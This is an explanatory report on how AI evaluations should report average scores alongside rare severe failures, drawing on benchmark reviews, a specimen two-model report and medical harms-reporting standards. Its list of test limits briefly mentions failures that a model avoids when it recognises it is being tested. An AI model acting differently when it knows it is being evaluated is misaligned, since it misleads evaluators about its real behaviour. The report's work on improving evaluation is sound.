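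In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers analysed 26 benchmarks and identified 57 ways a user could reach a wrong or unsupported conclusion about a model. They scored the benchmarks on five qualities, including intelligibility, which is whether users can understand the results. Every benchmark had significant risks in at least one of the five. They reason that a benchmark is unreliable for a person who misunderstands it, even if its measurements are correct.

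McGregor and colleagues multiply the severity of each problem by its likelihood, then add up how much a benchmark has reduced these risks. As with other severity-weighted scores, fixing several small problems can make up for leaving a serious one in place. The inputs are also expert judgements. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of 196 possible safeguards.

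### Evaluation Cards and combined scores

A proposal from June 2026 aims to let readers trace a headline score back to its evidence. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a public tool that combines information about models, benchmarks and results. It places each score in a hierarchy with five levels:

1. a family of related benchmarks
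2. a composite that combines several benchmarks, if there is one
3. the individual benchmark
4. a part of it, such as the algebra questions in a maths test
5. the metric, or scoring rule

The claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, a version of MATH, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. Reuel and colleagues argue that without these details, readers can't tell at what level a claim is defensible. Their concern also applies to safety tests, which often combine results from several categories of risk.

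The tool also flags four kinds of problem: missing settings that others would need to repeat a test, incomplete documentation, the source of a result and its known risks, and differences that make scores hard to compare. These flags can show that an average combines unlike tests, but they don't measure how serious the underlying failures are. Because the hierarchy ends with the scoring rule, an evaluator could add a severe-failure rate as a separate metric beside accuracy. If accuracy is the only metric, all errors still count equally, even when the score is traced to its source.

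Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the degree of randomness in the model's answers. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the tool looks for. These figures partly reflect what the tool can extract from public sources, so a detail buried in a long document might count as missing.

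For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Such differences in ordinary scores are a reason to be cautious about failure rates well below 1%, which are usually based on far fewer observed failures.

### How common is uncertainty reporting?

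Uncertainty reporting appears to be uncommon. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing venues, only 16.0% of which used any statistical testing. The share that reported an interval around each score may be lower, since a benchmark can run a statistical test without reporting intervals. Yu and colleagues found severity levels in only 17% of safety benchmarks.

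ImpactBench tests whether chatbots support or harm people's wellbeing. Across 48,540 conversations, models avoided the harms it tested for in 53.1% of evaluations. A language model did the grading, and the majority of expert raters agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That level of agreement may be acceptable for comparing averages, but a grader that disagrees with experts in one out of six cases can't measure a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

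Developers may calculate error bars without publishing them. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post in the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum*, criticized system cards for still generally lacking uncertainty intervals. It quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who said that the company measures error bars internally. He blamed their absence from publications on bad convention, laziness and the attempt to write for a worldwide audience. Anthropic's 2026 summaries describe some results as "within error bars", which suggests some progress since then, but they don't give the size of the error bars.

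Sanders also pointed out that the sample size can be ambiguous, since a model that answers 150 questions ten times each gives 1,500 answers to only 150 different questions.

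## What should a report of both average and rare failures contain?

A report should give the average score with a labelled interval. A separate table should give the number of failures at each severity level, the number of runs, and an upper bound on each failure rate. Readers also need to know who decided what counts as severe, how many failures to expect in use, what a typical and a worst result look like, and which failures the test could not have found. Researchers have tested few of these parts on readers. Medicine has had detailed guidance on reporting harms since 2004, but many trial reports still don't follow it.

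### A specimen report

Suppose an evaluator asks models A and B to summarise medicine leaflets for patients. A scores 91 in 98% of its runs and 41 in the other 2%, while B scores 83 in half its runs and 97 in the other half. The evaluator also sends each model 1,000 requests for dangerous advice and finds no severe failures. In this imaginary example, the leaflet results match the models' true rates exactly.

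> Models A and B each summarised 400 different leaflets once. Both averaged 90 out of 100 (95% confidence interval for the average: 89.3 to 90.7). This interval does not show how much individual summaries vary. Three hospital pharmacists with no ties to either developer graded the summaries. Before the test, they defined a minor failure as a summary that needs correcting (a score of 51 to 84) and a severe failure as one that could injure a patient who relied on it (50 or lower). In the safety test, a severe failure is an answer that would help someone cause serious injury. A language model graded that test and caught about 90% of severe failures in a sample that people also checked.

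| Failure | Model | Failures | Runs | Observed rate per 10,000 runs | 95% upper bound per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, leaflets | A | 0 | 400 | 0 | 75 |
| Minor, leaflets | B | 200 | 400 | 5,000 | 5,420 |
| Severe, leaflets | A | 8 | 400 | 200 | 358 |
| Severe, leaflets | B | 0 | 400 | 0 | 75 |
| Severe, safety test | A | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 33 |
| Severe, safety test | B | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 33 |

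> At 2,000 summaries a month, model A would probably produce about 40 severe failures, or 72 if its true rate is at the upper bound. Model B's upper bound allows up to 15. The safety test result cannot be converted to a monthly figure because nobody knows how often users would ask for dangerous advice. A typical summary by model A was accurate but left out how to store the medicine. Its worst summary gave the maximum daily dose as the dose to take every four hours. Model B's better summaries had no important gaps, and its worst left out a common side effect. All leaflets and requests were in English and each run was a single exchange, so the tests could not have revealed failures in other languages or in long conversations. They also could not have revealed failures under new kinds of attack, or failures that a model avoids when it recognises a test. The safety test would probably miss a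 failure that occurs once in 2,000 such requests.

### The reasons for each part

A report should still include the average because most users mainly experience ordinary performance. It should also label the interval around the average, because many readers mistake it for the range of individual results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks in AI model reports, already requires, at minimum, a measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level stated for any confidence interval. For full credit, evaluators must also state the number of runs. Evaluation reports often fall well short of this. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 reports of results from studies of AI hiring tools and found that 21 gave a single figure with no measure of variability.

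The table separates severity levels because a plain count of failures would mislead readers. It would show 200 failures for B and 8 for A, and readers who judge risk by how often failures occur would choose A. The counts and denominators let readers check or recalculate the rates. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

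Nobody seems to have tested a complete report like this one on readers. The table shows how far existing experiments support each part.

| Part of the report | Tested on readers? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled 95% interval | Yes, with mixed results | A caption reduced misreadings but did not eliminate them |
| Failures by severity | Only with investments | A stated chance of a large loss made people much more cautious |
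| Upper bounds | No | Statistical calculation |
| Threshold and who set it | No | Another threshold can reverse the ranking of A and B |
| Expected failures in use | No | Readers would otherwise have to calculate them |
| Typical and worst case | Partly | Trust depended on how severe or reasonable a visible error seemed |
| Failures the test could not find | No | Clean runs set no limit on failures with untested kinds of input |

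### What to write instead of "no failures observed"

For the safety test, a developer could replace "no failures observed" with this:

> The grader flagged no severe failures in 1,000 runs, each with a different request for dangerous advice. Allowing for the roughly 10% of severe failures that the grader misses, the true rate could be as high as 33 per 10,000 such requests, at 95% confidence.

In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave surgeons similar advice in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urging them to remember the rule of three when a published complication rate is zero or when they have not yet had a disaster of their own. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any claim of zero complications how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. For an AI test, the equivalent information is the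 grader's catch rate and the number of runs.

An upper bound can also mislead if readers treat it as an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that appear only after a medicine goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effects seem more common than they are. If a trial of 1,000 patients had no cases, the bound would be 0.3%. The side effect would then count as "uncommon" under the European convention, even if it affects only one patient in 100,000.

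Adding upper bounds together exaggerates the risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If evaluators check the same 1,000 runs for ten kinds of harm and find none, each kind has an upper bound of 0.3%. The ten bounds add up to 3%, but the bound for any harm at all is still 0.3%, because all 1,000 runs were clean. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions later. It recommends using everything already known about the risk to estimate a full range of probabilities. That may be better for an expert decision, but a public report would then depend on prior beliefs that readers may not share. One compromise is to publish the bound with the raw counts, so that experts can do their own analysis.

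### What different readers need

A regulator deciding whether to allow a model must be able to check the results. The report should therefore include the outcome of every run, proof that the threshold was set before the test, the grader's error rates and the full record of each severe failure.

Purchasers need to adapt the results to their own work. A hospital that produces 500 leaflets a month can divide the specimen's monthly figures by four, but it also needs to know whether its leaflets resemble those in the test. Knowing whether failures recur on the same items would help it decide whether a second attempt is a useful safeguard.

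For a general reader, a few sentences may be enough:

> Both models scored 90 out of 100 on average. Eight of Model A's 400 summaries contained errors that could injure a patient, including one that gave a dangerous dose. Model B made no such errors in its 400 summaries, but half of them needed minor corrections. The test did not cover other languages or long conversations.

This division is an inference from what each group has to decide. The reader experiments did not compare regulators, purchasers and the public.

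### How medical trials report harms

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. The main checklist had only one item on harms, so the CONSORT group published a separate extension in 2004. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues updated the extension in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (2023) because trial reports still often left out harms, even serious ones. They cite research on psychiatric drug trials whose published reports left out more than half of the deaths and suicides.

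The update changed 13 items in the main checklist and added three. Under the new items, authors must:

- describe whether and how they identified outcomes they had not planned in advance, and any rule they used to select them
- give a reason for omitting any outcome and tell readers where to find the data
- report zero events if no harms occurred

Authors must also give the number of patients behind each analysis and report harms as precisely as benefits. Junqueira and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. Severe low blood sugar affected 31 of 4,717 patients on the drug and 55 of 4,715 on a placebo. The drug group's risk was 44% lower, but the difference was only about 0.5 percentage points, so readers need both figures. The same table lists thyroid cancer, with no cases in either group, so readers know the researchers looked for it.

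Some of the advice about wording applies directly to AI. Authors should avoid calling a treatment "safe", because readers may think it causes no harm. They should also be careful when combining events, since a broad category can hide cases of bleeding among cases of bruising.

Under CONSORT, harms have their own counts and denominators but appear in the same article and abstract as the benefits. Many readers see only the abstract. A separate guideline is also easy to ignore. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) examined 184 drug trials in four leading journals and found that none cited CONSORT's 2004 extension on harms. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since merged items from the harms guidance into the main checklist.

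Compliance with the 2004 extension has been poor. Junqueira and colleagues report that, in reviews covering 522 trials, between 9% and 69% of trials followed its recommendations, depending on the item, and that reporting improved only slightly after its publication. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) compared seven reviews of almost 800 trials. The share of trials that gave denominators for harms ranged from 17% to 84% across the reviews.

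When a report doesn't mention harms, readers can't tell whether none occurred or they were left out. This was true of serious events in 44 of the 184 trials that Phillips and colleagues examined. Only six trials explicitly reported that there were none. The ambiguity also hampers later research. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* counted only studies that mentioned the event in question, because the others might have had no cases or might not have reported them.

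It is too early to judge the 2022 update. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* scored eight trials against it, and the typical trial met half of the applicable items. But those trials date from 2011 to 2023, so most authors could not have used the new checklist. Scores on the older checklist seemed to improve over time, according to *Reporting of side-effects in clinical trials of psilocybin-assisted psychotherapy for psychiatric conditions*. Phillips and Cornelius (2025, *Trials special series*) still describe the analysis and reporting of harms in trials generally as rudimentary.

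### Objections to reporting severe failures separately

Readers may overreact to a small stated risk, as the experiments with gambles and investments suggest. Medicine has a related problem called the nocebo effect, in which patients who hear about a possible harm report it more often. Showing both models in one table, with the same denominator, at least lets readers compare the risks. This may not be enough when a test finds no severe failures, as with Model B, whose upper bound of 75 per 10,000 could still alarm people. More testing would help, since 3,000 runs without a severe failure would lower the bound to 10 per 10,000.

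Developers can choose a threshold that flatters their model, such as 40 for model A, whose severe failures score 41. Mayo-Wilson, Fusco and colleagues (2019), in *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials*, show how much such choices can exclude. The full report of one trial of the psychiatric drug quetiapine listed 316 kinds of adverse event. A rule that included every event affecting at least 1% of patients in any group would have kept 126. Where the public reports stated a rule, they included only events that affected at least 10% of patients on the drug and were twice as common as with the placebo, which left five.

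Junqueira and colleagues therefore advise against thresholds for deciding which harms to report. An AI evaluator needs a threshold to calculate a severe-failure rate, but can publish all the scores so that readers can try other thresholds. Fixing the threshold before the test also helps, and Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators in their checklist to relate their conclusions to decision criteria set in advance. But a developer who already knows how a model tends to fail can still choose a convenient threshold before the official test, which is why outsiders choose the threshold in the specimen.

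Severity also depends on the user. A missing side effect might be a minor fault to a pharmacist who checks every summary, but a serious one to a patient who reads nothing else. Similarly, in medical research, a harm that doctors consider mild can still spoil a patient's quality of life or lead the patient to stop treatment. Separate counts for each severity level, with a description of the level, let users apply their own weights. But if the graders put missing side effects and missing storage advice in one category, a patient can't separate them without the original summaries.

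A longer report may get less attention. Kaur's template for a safety test with no failures has 22 fields for each category of harm, including several that only a statistician would understand. Experts who helped revise CONSORT also worried about length. The team showed them a draft with the harms items built into the main checklist, and most items needed only small changes. AI developers could put the failure table beside the average and move the technical fields to an appendix. It is unclear whether readers would look at the table. Authors may also fill in a long form poorly, and in medicine they had particular trouble with checklist items that combined several requirements.

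Details of failures may help people misuse a model. This matters most for safety tests, since a prompt that produces instructions for a weapon, unlike an example of a wrong dose in a leaflet, is useful to an attacker. Developers can publish the number, severity and general type of failures, and show the prompts only to regulators and outside evaluators. But attackers may learn where to look from the general type alone, and the public has to trust the people who have seen the prompts. Nobody seems to have measured how much such reports help attackers.

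Finally, developers who report failures candidly may look worse than those who stay silent. Suppose one developer finds no severe failures in 100 runs and another finds five in 10,000 runs of the same test. The first result looks better, but the upper bound on its failure rate is about 295 per 10,000, compared with about 11 for the second. If readers compare upper bounds, developers therefore benefit from testing thoroughly.

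A shared reporting format would make omissions easier to notice. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov collects serious adverse events in a standard table. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared registry entries with journal articles about the same 202 trials. It found that 99% of the registry entries listed all serious events for each treatment group, compared with only 63% of the articles. A shared format wouldn't make the tests equally demanding, so a developer that used easier requests could still report fewer failures and a lower upper bound on their rate.
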